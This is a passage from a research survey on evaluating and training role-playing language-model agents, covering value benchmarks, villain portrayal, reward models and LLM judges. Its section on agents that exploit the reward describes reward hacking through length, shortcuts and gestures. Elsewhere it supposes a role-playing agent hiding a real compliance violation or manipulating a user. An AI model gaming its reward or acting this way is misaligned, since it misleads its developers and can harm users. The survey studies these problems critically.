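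Of the models tested, GLM-4 came closest to the characters' values, but the models still fell short of the characters in the consistency, stability and flexibility of their values. Wang, Chen and Xiao give no scores and don't define these three terms, so their account doesn't show how large the shortfalls are. Stability and flexibility can conflict, because a character might reasonably put safety first during a war and freedom first afterwards. The Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard* concentrates on changes that lack such a reason. For example, it tests whether, after a game of chess, a simulated Joan of Arc still cares more about tradition than a simulated Elvis does.

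Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *RoleCDE* that RVBench's dilemmas often have little to do with the character's role, and that questionnaire answers may reflect biases from a model's training text. *Value Portrait*, a benchmark for language models in general, instead takes its items from real conversations with users and relates each item to the measured values of human raters.

### Does a role change the model's values?

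A questionnaire can only measure a character's values if the role changes the model's answers. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, found that the role often changes them very little. They tested seven models on the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. For each questionnaire, they gave the models 200 random personas, each a short list of facts such as age, income, occupation and religion. On average, about 60% of the responses fell on a single option out of six.

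They measure this inertia with

I = 1 − H / log₂ 6

where H is the entropy of the answers in bits, which is higher when the answers are more spread out. If every persona gives the same answer, I is 1. If the answers are spread evenly over all six options, I is 0, and if they are split evenly between two options, it is about 0.61. Inertia was 0.50 for fairness and 0.46 for harm, with about 90% of answers in two neighbouring options. For loyalty, authority and purity it was only 0.17 to 0.20.

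Religion had a large effect on one value, tradition. In the three models where this analysis was possible, the average tradition score was 2.48 for personas with no religion and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Lee and colleagues suspect that some of this difference reflects stereotypes.

The index has no human baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the inertia is a fault. Most people, whatever their income or religion, would agree, for example, that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. Lee and colleagues also report that three separate sets of personas gave almost identical average scores, with correlations of about 0.99. But almost any survey would give similar results, since three random samples of 200 people from the same population also have similar averages.

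The personas also contained no values, whereas a profile of Joffrey would. Rozen and colleagues tested how much mentioning a value helps. Six models filled in the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts. One prompt contained only the questionnaire. The others added a name, demographic details, a short invented biography or a single value, such as obeying all rules and laws. The researchers then mapped each model's values, placing those that rose and fell together close to each other, and compared the map with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. A distance of 0 between the maps would be a perfect match.

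With the questionnaire alone, the distance between Gemini Pro's map and the human one was 0.87. Adding names to the prompt reduced the distance to 0.71, and adding a single value reduced it to 0.11. Including one value in the prompt also raised the model's scores for neighbouring values and lowered its scores for opposite ones. A profile that mentions only Joffrey's love of power should therefore make the model rate kindness lower.

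The models still scored lower than people on dominance. People averaged −1.40, the lowest of all 19 values. With the single-value prompts, the six models averaged between −1.72 and −2.30, even though some of those prompts told the model to value power.

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, extended this approach to behaviour. They told seven models to imagine being a person with one dominant value, such as power, which the prompt described in terms of status and control over people and resources. The models then took tests of their values and of various behaviours, and the researchers checked whether the two were related in the same way as in people. The average score, where 1 would mean an identical pattern of correlations, was 0.78 for a game that set the player's own gain against charity, 0.73 for everyday behaviour, 0.64 for Big Five traits, 0.45 for choosing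 causes to donate to, and 0.39 for helping and sharing.

These results show that one stated value can shape a wide range of answers in a human-like way. But most of the "behaviour" is answers to more questionnaires, and the charity game is the closest to an actual decision. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave models real tasks, character descriptions did not restore the lost link between how models described themselves and how they behaved.

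Yehudai and colleagues also replaced the description of the value with a completed questionnaire, so the model had to infer the person's values from the ratings. The average match with human behaviour patterns fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the ratings, but Qwen3-235B's match fell from 0.56 to 0.17. Describing what a character wants in a sentence therefore seems safer than listing scores, at least for some models.

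### RoleCDE: choosing between the role and the norm

RoleCDE tests decisions in which the role and ordinary ethics conflict. Lai and colleagues began with 8,000 one-sentence descriptions of people, such as a trade compliance officer who gives advice on export rules. GPT-4o expanded each description into a profile and wrote a scenario for it. The officer, for example, has to decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. GPT-4o then wrote three "alignment values", the ethical expectations in that situation, and one role value that directly opposes them. Each conflict became an easy, a medium and a hard dilemma. After manual checks, 7,957 scenarios and 23,871 dilemmas remained. For 32% of the scenarios, at least one of four annotators doubted that the conflict was strong, and a fifth person made the final decision.

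The model plays the person, chooses option A or B and gives a reason. An LLM judge sorts each response into one of four types, according to which side the model took and whether it weighed both sides first. The main measure, the decision bias ratio, is

DBR = (RF + RC) / (RF + RC + AC + AF)

RF (role-following) counts choices for the role value made without weighing the options, and RC (role-compromise) counts those made after weighing them. AF and AC are the corresponding counts for the alignment values. The table shows percentages for 9 of the 17 models.

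| Model | Role, without weighing (RF) | Role, after weighing (RC) | Alignment, after weighing (AC) | Alignment, without weighing (AF) | DBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 26.8 | 14.7 | 58.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 37.2 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 19.8 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.5 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 18.2 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.8 | 8.4 | 11.0 | 37.9 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 21.9 | 27.3 | 50.8 |
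| GLM-4.6 | 32.3 | 10.0 | 26.8 | 30.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 3.5 | 28.6 | 48.4 | 23.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.2 | 3.4 | 68.6 | 18.7 | 12.6 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that models systematically default to alignment values even in a role. That is true of 12 models, but the first five in the table chose the role value more than half the time. The newer models in two families were much less willing to do so. The ratio fell from 58.5% for GPT-4.1 to 24.6% for GPT-5.1, and from 51.2% for DeepSeek-V3 to 23.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. (GPT-5.1's four percentages add up to only 85. By the paper's own formula its ratio would be 29.1%, which is still low.)

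Claude Haiku 4.5 usually weighed the role value before rejecting it when it chose the alignment side, while DeepSeek-V3.2 more often ignored the role value. This difference may partly reflect writing style, because the judge was instructed to treat words such as "although" and "however" as signs of weighing.

Harder dilemmas had little effect on how often models took the role's side. The kind of role mattered more, but its effect varied by model. GPT-4.1 took the role's side in 70% of dilemmas about sports and 46% of those about care work, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B did so in 12% and 21%.

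These choices are probably not all failures of role-play. In one hard dilemma, a community leader must choose between treating residents fairly and giving in to an influential resident who could help her career. She is described as someone who connects her neighbourhood and reports local problems. Nothing in that description suggests her assigned role value, which is to champion "personal gain over communal considerations". Qwen2.5-7B chose fairness, and RoleCDE counted this as a choice against the role. The models' instructions even describe the three alignment values as the persona's own, alongside the conflicting role value. GPT-4o wrote the role values to create a conflict, without the hundreds of pages of evidence that support Joffrey's. RoleCDE is therefore a good test of whether a model will follow a stated value against ordinary ethics, but a weaker test of whether it understands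 a character.

### What RoleCDE training gains and costs

Lai and colleagues then trained two small models to favor the role value. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from example answers consistent with the role value. In direct preference optimization, it learned from pairs of answers to prefer the one consistent with the role value. The ranges in the table cover the eight categories of role.

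| Model | DBR before training | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6–15% | 80–89% | 71–82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9–24% | 55–71% | 52–74% |

Telling the untrained models to think step by step raised the ratio by less than 3 percentage points in every category. Training changed the models' choices, but it may not have taught them to reason from a character's values. Option A was always the ethical choice and option B always the role's choice, so a model could have improved just by learning to pick B. The trained models' reasons did become more similar to the role values, which suggests they learned more than that. Swapping the options would test whether the models relied on the option's position, but Lai and colleagues report no such test. They also built the training data from RoleCDE's own dilemmas.

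The measured losses were modest. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 65.6% to 62.6% with fine-tuning and to 62.4% with preference training. Llama's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 30.1% to 27.7% with fine-tuning and to 26.8% with preference training. Most other changes were under one point, and Llama's general knowledge score rose. The fine-tuned Qwen scored slightly lower on an older role-playing test.

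Lai and colleagues did not report whether the trained models became less safe. This is the most important risk, because the training rewards choices such as putting personal gain over fairness. A model might make such choices only when playing a role, or it might become more willing to make them for any user who asks.

### Why villains are harder to play

A model can make a villain's choice and still write a poor villain. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested the writing. They took scenes from CoSER and had Gemini 2.5 Pro label each character's traits and moral level. Villains made up only 2.6% of the labelled portrayals, so the researchers built a balanced test set with 200 characters at each of four levels. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it the profile and the scene. LLM raters then listed every inconsistency with the character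 and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × D_m + 0.15 × T

where D is the sum of the severity ratings, D_m is the highest single one, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The table shows the averages for all the models.

| Moral level | Example or description | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good | Means well but may use questionable methods | 3.14 |
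| 3. Egoists | Puts self-interest first without necessarily being malicious | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains | Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Nearly three-quarters of the decline occurs between levels 2 and 3, so selfishness causes most of the difficulty and outright malice adds little. The pattern was the same whether the prompt said "you are" the character or "you are playing" the character. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help. Portrayals of villains scored 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it.

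The bonus for speaking turns makes the size of the gap between paragons and villains uncertain. It is meant to offset the extra chances for error in a long dialogue, but at 0.15 points per turn, four extra turns add 0.60 points, which is as large as the whole gap. If villains spoke less in these scenes, part of the gap would come from the bonus.

In one example, Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense contest of hints and calculated smiles. Claude Opus 4.1 had Maeve call Erawan an arrogant fool and had him threaten to send her back in pieces. The second version is more openly hostile but less faithful, because neither character would lose control so easily. The results for individual villains are also consistent with models playing open aggression better than manipulation. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive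 thug of *Trainspotting*, was among the easiest to play, while the cold, scheming Kate of *East of Eden* was among the hardest.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. They point out that negative traits had a higher average penalty than positive ones (3.41 against 3.16). But some of their trait scores don't fit this explanation. Loyalty in moral paragons had a penalty of 3.43, higher than cruelty in villains at 3.33, and loyalty in villains had the highest penalty, 3.74. Models may be poor at playing any trait that depends on a character's history with someone else.

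The ranking of models is also mixed evidence. GLM-4.6 scored highest on villains, at 2.96, but ranked only tenth on a general chatbot leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.1 was near the top of that leaderboard but came 16th of 18 on villains, which Yi and colleagues attribute to its strong safety training. However, they did not measure how much safety training each model had, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max took the two lowest places. Jun and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared one model before and after preference training, so only the training changed.

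The two tests also gave different results for DeepSeek-V3, which chose the role's side in just over half of RoleCDE's dilemmas but ranked 17th at playing villains. A model can be willing to choose selfishly and still lack the skill to write a subtle liar.

### How far should a faithful portrayal go?

Yi and colleagues argue that models should learn to distinguish fictional antagonism from harmful content. Fiction and some simulations need convincing villains. For example, a trainee practising fraud detection learns little from a simulated con artist who keeps admitting to the fraud. Jun and colleagues' remedy suggests that models can play villains more faithfully without writing much that a safety filter would flag.

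Developers' published rules allow for such characters. *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic classes words spoken as another character as "performative assertions", which may be false without being dishonest, so Claude can play a liar without lying. This exception does not settle the question of harm, because a fictional poisoner's speech can still contain a recipe that works. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, since revised) likewise listed both empowering users and preventing serious harm among the company's goals.

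The case for limits is stronger when a character can affect someone outside the story. Yehudai and colleagues warn that the methods they used to give models values could also produce convincing personas for fraud or disinformation. Many characters in RoleCDE have ordinary jobs, and companies may want agents to do similar work. A compliance agent with access to real shipping records could hide an actual violation because its character values profit.

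Lee and colleagues propose different standards for different values. They think it is good that a persona cannot easily change a model's views on harm and fairness. They are more worried about the same inertia on tradition and authority, where people differ and a model that always gives the same answer misrepresents many of them. This standard is sensible for simulating a population, but in fiction it would lead a model to play cruel characters, such as Joffrey, as merciful.

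For fiction, it may matter more whom the character is talking to. In a scene with several characters, Maeve can deceive Erawan, and the reader enjoys watching. In a private chat, the only person she can manipulate is the user. A faithful portrayal would then require the model to manipulate a real person, which safety training tries to prevent, and the user may not always notice when the manipulation is no longer part of the fiction.

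## Human ratings and the reward models trained on them

Researchers can look up what Jean Valjean decided in the novel, but they have no comparable record of whether a portrayal of him is convincing, so they ask people to judge it. Collecting these judgments is slow and expensive, so researchers often train a reward model on them and use its scores to compare agents or train new ones.

### What raters do

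One approach is to let raters talk to the agent. For *CharacterGLM* (2023), ten annotators each created two characters and talked to 11 models for at least 20 turns. They rated consistency with the profile, human-likeness, engagement, fluency, safety and correctness. If they used every character with every model, this took at least 4,400 turns of conversation. The raters experienced the agents much as users would, but each had different conversations, so a low score could reflect an awkward character or a dull topic rather than a weak model.

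Other researchers give all their raters the same text. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (Zhu, 2026), five annotators rated single sentences rewritten in a character's style. In *CPO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three graduate students read two 15-turn conversations about the same scenario and chose a winner or declared a tie. Comparing conversations is easier than scoring them because raters don't have to decide what each score means.

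Most replies also don't show some of the qualities being rated. For this reason CharacterBench, a set of 22,859 human-rated samples covering 3,956 characters, separates what it calls dense and sparse dimensions. *Character-R1* (2026) explains that raters can judge morality and believability in any reply, but memory, knowledge, persona and emotion only when the conversation calls for them. CharacterBench therefore includes questions designed to bring out each one. Without such questions, a middling memory score might only mean that the conversation didn't call for memory.

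### Why raters disagree

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example in which three models continue a conversation between Sasuke Uchiha and Orochimaru, from the comic *Naruto*. The replies differ, but it is hard to say which is best.

Raters may also want different things from a portrayal, such as the character's familiar vocabulary or the original meaning, and so rank the same sentences differently. In one of Zhu's test sentences, Zhong Li says that he has no particular plans for the weekend and will keep training. The large model GLM-4.7 turned this into a speech about the power of the Geo element, the study of alchemy and his contract with Liyue, his homeland in the game. Zhu's annotators gave GLM-4.7 the lowest average for preserving meaning, 3.24 out of 5, against 4.41 for Zhu's own small model. But they gave it the highest average for naturalness,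 3.02 against 2.83, although that criterion was supposed to exclude forced catchphrases.

Polish can also affect ratings. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, noticed that annotators sometimes preferred a model's reply to the original line from a novel or script because the original was less polished. After a language model rewrote the original lines to match the style of the model replies, the disagreement rate fell from 14.2% to 2.8%. Ding and colleagues treat the earlier choices as misjudgements, which is reasonable if the question is which reply is truer to the character. But a reader who simply prefers the polished version isn't wrong.

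Researchers usually report agreement with kappa or a similar statistic. The formula for kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ye and colleagues report a kappa of 0.473 for their three student raters. If wins, losses and ties were equally common, two raters would agree by chance a third of the time, and this kappa would mean they agreed on about 65% of the conversations. Zhu reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. It can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. Alpha was 0.61 for meaning, 0.56 for naturalness and 0.55 for usability, so the raters' disagreement about usability was 45% of what chance would produce.

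Averaging many ratings cancels out random disagreement, so a study can find a real difference between two agents even when its raters often disagree. But a preference that most raters share, such as a liking for catchphrases, remains in the average, and a reward model trained on their ratings will learn it too.

### CharacterEval and CharacterRM

CharacterEval, which Tu and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to automate such ratings for role-play. Wang, Chen and Xiao describe it as having 1,785 Chinese conversations, 77 characters from novels and scripts, and 13 metrics. Five of the metrics make up character consistency, the main measure in Peng and Chen's name-hiding experiment. Three more cover conversational ability (fluency, coherence and consistency), and four cover attractiveness (human-likeness, communication skills, variety of expression and empathy). The thirteenth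 comes from a personality test. Tu and colleagues also trained a reward model, CharacterRM, on human annotations. Its scores correlated better with human judgements than GPT-4's did, but it had the advantage of learning from people's ratings, while GPT-4 worked from instructions. The comparison is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Researchers still use these scores. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (June 2026) uses the reward models of both CharacterEval and CharacterBench. The two can rank the same model very differently. When Ye and colleagues ran the same models on both in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.95 on CharacterEval, below every small model they had fine-tuned (3.16 to 3.38), but 3.77 on CharacterBench, above all of them (3.29 to 3.59). Its CharacterRM scores were 4.38 for human-likeness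 but only 1.70 for behaviour and 1.34 for exposure of knowledge. An agent's rank therefore depends a good deal on which qualities the benchmark measures.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

Most reward models learn from comparisons, using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every reply has a positive strength s, and the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is A's share of the total:

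P(A preferred) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

With strengths of 3 and 1, people would prefer A 75% of the time. A neural network more easily produces a score r that can be any number, positive or negative, so the strength is written as e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change it, and a score of 4 has no meaning on its own.

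During training, the model scores both replies in a pair, and the error is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the reply that people preferred. The error is 0.31 if the preferred reply scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, and the correction to the scores is almost three times as large in the second case. After training on many thousands of pairs, the model can score replies that nobody has rated.

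### What RoleRMBench found

Ding and colleagues built RoleRMBench to test reward models. Each item has a profile, a conversation and two possible final replies, and a reward model is correct if it gives the higher score to the reply that people preferred. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The items cover seven capabilities: narrative, scene transitions, role consistency, following instructions, safety, coherence over many turns, and attractiveness.

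Three annotators with at least a master's degree in language technology judged every pair and kept it only if one reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. In a sample of 1,000 candidate pairs, 713 passed an automatic filter and only 172 of those passed the human check. The benchmark therefore consists of fairly clear cases, and a reward model would probably do worse on an ordinary mix of replies.

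The table shows the percentage of correct choices, with four of the seven capabilities.

| Model | Average of all seven | Narrative | Role consistency | Safety | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B, the best ready-made reward model | 70.58 | 70.37 | 67.61 | 66.10 | 75.00 |
| GPT-4o | 69.12 | 66.67 | 66.90 | 78.81 | 67.65 |
| GPT-5 | 67.55 | 69.44 | 66.20 | 60.17 | 62.50 |
| CharacterRM | 61.11 | 59.26 | 56.34 | 52.54 | 55.88 |
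| RoleRM, trained by Ding and colleagues | 88.32 | 90.74 | 80.28 | 91.53 | 88.24 |

The differences among the first three models mean little. The published percentages imply that the benchmark has only about 430 pairs, which gives an average near 70% a margin of error of roughly 4 points. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were tested in two ways, by choosing between the replies and by scoring each one, and the table shows the better result for each model. CharacterRM did worse than ten general-purpose reward models, although it was made for role-play.

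In Ding and colleagues' results, the 17 existing reward models were least reliable on role consistency, the quality closest to role fidelity. They averaged 56.8% on it, the lowest of the seven qualities, and 59.6% on narrative, although the paper concludes that reward models have the most trouble with narrative. Role consistency was also RoleRM's weakest area.

### How RoleRM learned from ranked replies

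To train RoleRM, annotators ranked five replies to the same message. They picked the best and the worst first, then ordered the rest. Ding and colleagues tried three ways of turning a ranking from A (best) to E (worst) into pairs:

| Method | Pairs from one ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | Training never settled |
| Best and worst | A against all others, and E against B, C and D | Quick improvement, then fluctuation |
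| All pairs | All ten combinations | Steady improvement for two passes through the data, then a slight decline |

The neighbouring pairs are enough to reconstruct the whole ranking if preferences are consistent, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. But they also include the most doubtful judgements, because neighbouring replies are the closest in quality. Removing uncertain rankings made the other two methods more stable. Having several experts recheck only the best and worst replies in uncertain cases helped further.

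The final model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on about 205,000 pairs from the ranking work, 50,000 samples from existing role-play datasets and more than 100,000 general preference pairs. Its method is called "continuous implicit preferences", but the training uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula on either-or choices.

The abstract's gain of "over 24%" is relative. RoleRM beat InternLM2-20B's score of 70.58 by 17.7 percentage points, or 25%. That gap is far too large to be chance, but RoleRM had two advantages. Its training data drew on the same four collections as the benchmark (CoSER, RoleMRC, CharacterBench and CharacterEval), and its annotators ranked replies by the same seven capabilities. Ding and colleagues kept the training and test samples separate, so RoleRM can't have memorised the answers. But unlike its rivals, it was trained on this team's definition of a good reply.

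The way the pairs were built may also have helped RoleRM. In the benchmark, the preferred replies are lines from novels and scripts that DeepSeek-V3.1 has rephrased, and the same model wrote many of the rejected ones. Ding and colleagues prepared some of the training data in a similar way, so RoleRM could have learned to recognise a rephrased original. The drop in human disagreement after rephrasing suggests that people could no longer identify the originals by their style, but a model may detect subtler signs. A benchmark by another team, with different sources and criteria, would show how much of the 17.7 points remains without these advantages.

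### Transfer to new characters and criteria

Wang, Chen and Xiao state that role-play reward models generalise poorly and often need separate training for each type of character or each criterion. They cite no test of this, but *ChARM* tests it for characters.

Fang and colleagues trained one reward model for consistency with the character's knowledge and another for attractiveness, each with fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled pairs to start with. They suspected that the Bradley–Terry formula copes badly with role-play because it treats a close call like an obvious choice. Their version subtracts a margin M from the score gap:

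P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B − M))

The margin M is large when the model is much more likely to write the preferred reply than the rejected one. With M = 1, a reward gap of 1 counts as a tie, so training keeps widening it. With M = −1, the same gap counts as 2, so training changes it little. The margin therefore reduces the influence of human choices that are unlikely under the model, which is useful when the annotator made a mistake but harmful when the annotator noticed something the model's probabilities don't reflect.

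They tested the models on 1,000 pairs with characters from the training data and 1,000 with new ones. The table shows percent agreement with human choices.

| Training | Knowledge, familiar characters | Knowledge, new characters | Attractiveness, familiar characters | Attractiveness, new characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 62.2 | 50.8 | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| With the margin | 73.8 | 63.4 | 73.6 | 59.2 |
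| With the margin and extra pairs chosen by the model | 74.4 | 64.4 | 73.8 | 62.6 |

On new characters, the plain model did no better than chance, and the best version lost 10 to 11 points. This supports the survey's claim, although the two sets of pairs may also have differed in difficulty. It is doubtful that the extra pairs help on new characters. Fang and colleagues repeated that step four times, and the published scores match the best round for each model. By the fourth round, accuracy on attractiveness had fallen to 58.8%, slightly below its starting level.

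A shortage of data is a simpler explanation for the plain model's failure than its formula, which is probably not the main cause. RoleRM used the same formula with over 40 times as many pairs and reached 88% on its own benchmark. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because Ding and colleagues don't report results for new characters separately.

Evidence is mixed on whether reward models generalize to criteria they weren't trained on. CharacterRM, whose 12 metrics don't include safety, scored 52.5% on safety in RoleRMBench, which is close to chance. But InternLM2-20B reached 70.58% without role-play-specific training, so some of what people like in ordinary conversation carries over to role-play. RoleRM, a single model, scored at least 80% on each of the seven capabilities, so developers don't need a separate model for every criterion if the training data covers them all.

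A trained agent may transfer to new characters better than its reward model does. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) reports good results for its agent on unseen films and characters, but this test did not use the reward model to score other agents' replies to new characters.

### From isolated scores to comparisons

When a developer uses scores to train an agent, small errors can matter a great deal. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent write several replies to the same message and scores each one. It then calculates each reply's advantage:

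advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose four equally good replies score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82 because of random variation. Their advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, the same as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 1. Training therefore favors the fourth reply as strongly as if it had scored far higher than the others.

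Ye and colleagues propose comparative policy optimization (CPO), which gives the scoring model all 16 replies in a group at once so that it can compare them. The scoring model is Qwen2.5-72B, a general model given written criteria rather than one trained on human ratings. To test this approach, the researchers had people and models score five replies in each of 50 conversations. Scoring replies together raised the correlation with human scores by 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for GPT-4o and 15% for Qwen2.5-72B.

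The agents improved much less. The table gives each agent's score on CharacterEval, followed by its score on CharacterBench.

| Agent | Before reward training | GRPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.29, 3.33 | 3.30, 3.41 | 3.36, 3.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.38, 3.57 | 3.37, 3.55 | 3.38, 3.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.20, 3.29 | 3.16, 3.31 | 3.20, 3.36 |

CPO beats GRPO, as Ye and colleagues emphasise, but on CharacterEval two of the three agents trained with CPO scored the same as before training. For them, CPO only avoided the small losses that GRPO caused. Direct preference optimization, a simpler method that learned to prefer the best reply in each group to the worst, did better with the same kind of group scores. It reached 3.47 and 3.54 with Qwen2.5-7B, and 3.49 and 3.54 with Llama 3 8B. The comparisons seem useful, but CPO may not be the best way to learn from them.

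The researchers also created CharacterArena, in which two agents each hold a conversation with the same simulated user and DeepSeek-R1 picks the better one. CPO won more clearly there than with human raters. Ye and colleagues suggest that disagreement among the raters explains part of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B could also share preferences that people lack. The 294 character profiles in CharacterArena were also used for training, so a win there doesn't show how well CPO works on new characters.

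To check DeepSeek-R1 as a judge, five annotators labelled each of 200 pairs of conversations. When all five agreed, it chose the same winner 73.9% of the time. Its accuracy was lower when the annotators agreed less.

### Training on harder scenes

Better scores are no help if the agent only ever practises easy scenes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents*, published in September, trained a second model to find harder ones. Their system, AdvRole, has an Actor that plays the characters and a Rewriter that edits profiles and conversations. The Rewriter's reward is

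average score of three replies to the original scene − average score of three replies to the rewritten scene

so it earns more when its changes make the Actor do worse. The Actor then trains on the new scenes as well as the old ones, and the cycle runs three times.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the untrained agent scored 3.25 on CharacterEval. Reward training on the original scenes raised this to only 3.27. Training on scenes from an untrained Rewriter raised it to 3.37, and on scenes from the trained Rewriter to 3.43, so more varied scenes helped far more than the reward alone. The training scenes also came from CharacterEval, but the same agent improved from 0.57 to 0.64 on RAIDEN, a Chinese benchmark it had not trained on.

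A weakness of the Rewriter's reward is that contradictory profiles lower the Actor's score just as difficult ones do. Zhang and colleagues limit this by always rewriting the original scenes and by penalising any rewrite more than 50% longer than its source. They show that the rewritten scenes are more varied, but variety does not guarantee that a scene makes sense. Models produced all the scores in the main results, so it is unclear whether people would notice the improvement.

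### Agents that exploit the reward

Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises its score without getting better at the task. In role-play, the most commonly suspected method is writing longer replies. CPO penalises long replies, and AdvRole cuts the reward for English replies over 50 words until it reaches zero at 100 words, so a 75-word reply gets half the reward. These precautions show that developers expect the problem, but neither paper reports how long the replies become without them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) also warns that every term added to a reward, which would include a length limit, gives the model something else to exploit.

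Zhu's model writes a short plan for the style before it writes the sentence, and preference training was supposed to improve the sentence. After 60 steps, the model could tell the preferred sample from the rejected one in every pair. Yet its main style score, which gives no credit to sentences that lose too much of the original meaning, stayed at 0.610, and its average score for preserving meaning fell from 0.897 to 0.860. Zhu's explanation is that the model learned a shortcut, recognising the better plan instead of writing a better sentence. When both samples in a pair had the same plan, the style score rose to 0.632.

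The shortcut does not explain everything. Without the credit rule, the style score rose from 0.656 to 0.731 even with different plans, almost the same as with shared plans. The model had learned some style but lost some meaning. For Li Yunlong, the commander from *Drawing Sword*, ordinary preference training worked slightly better than Zhu's version.

A weak reward model can also make an agent worse. When Fang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on scores from the plain Bradley–Terry model, its conversational ability on CharacterEval fell from 3.69 to 3.57, while its attractiveness and knowledge scores rose slightly. GPT-4o's overall ratings of the agent on a separate test also fell, from 3.87 to 3.76 in Chinese and from 3.83 to 3.73 in English. The decline could come from exploitation of the reward model or simply from training on poor scores. Telling these apart would require knowing whether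 the agent's reward kept rising as its quality fell, which the paper does not report.

Rewards that a program can verify are harder to fool, but they may be too narrow. VeriRole, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with theirs, rewards agents for using specific hints in the profile and conversation. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's character consistency from 2.91 to 3.16 but lowered its conversational ability from 3.71 to 3.50.

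Gestures are another likely target. To create extra training pairs for ChARM, Fang and colleagues sometimes made a worse reply by deleting the character's actions, tone and expressions. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn that a scoff or a crossed arm is good in itself. CharacterEval also gives marks for gestures, and these marks accounted for most of GPT-4o's gain in the name-hiding experiment. After training with ChARM, Qwen2.5-7B's CharacterEval average rose from 3.25 to 3.58, above GPT-4o's 3.29. In the test scored by GPT-4o, however, it improved by less than 0.1 and stayed below GPT-4o in both languages. Human raters preferred the 32-billion-parameter version to GPT-4o, so the training brought real improvements in at least that model. Scoring the same replies with the gestures removed would show how much of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain on CharacterEval came from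 gestures.

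## LLM judges checked against people and known answers

Most scores for role fidelity come from LLM judges. Researchers can check a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's or by giving it questions with known answers. The results range from almost perfect agreement to little better than chance, depending largely on what the judge has to decide and what information it has.

### Forms of judging

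An agent playing Inspector Lestrade makes a mistake if it confirms Sherlock Holmes's deduction about the messenger at Baker Street, because Lestrade was not there to hear it. Each form of judging requires different knowledge to catch this mistake.

| Form | What the judge produces | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | A rating, often from 1 to 5 | That Lestrade was absent, and how serious the mistake is |
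| Pairwise choice | The better of two replies | Enough to prefer a reply in which Lestrade admits ignorance |
| Checklist | Yes or no to questions such as "Does Lestrade avoid confirming the deduction?" | Very little, because the question contains the fact |
| Deductions | A list of flaws, each of which takes points off 100 | That Lestrade was absent, with no hint about where to look |

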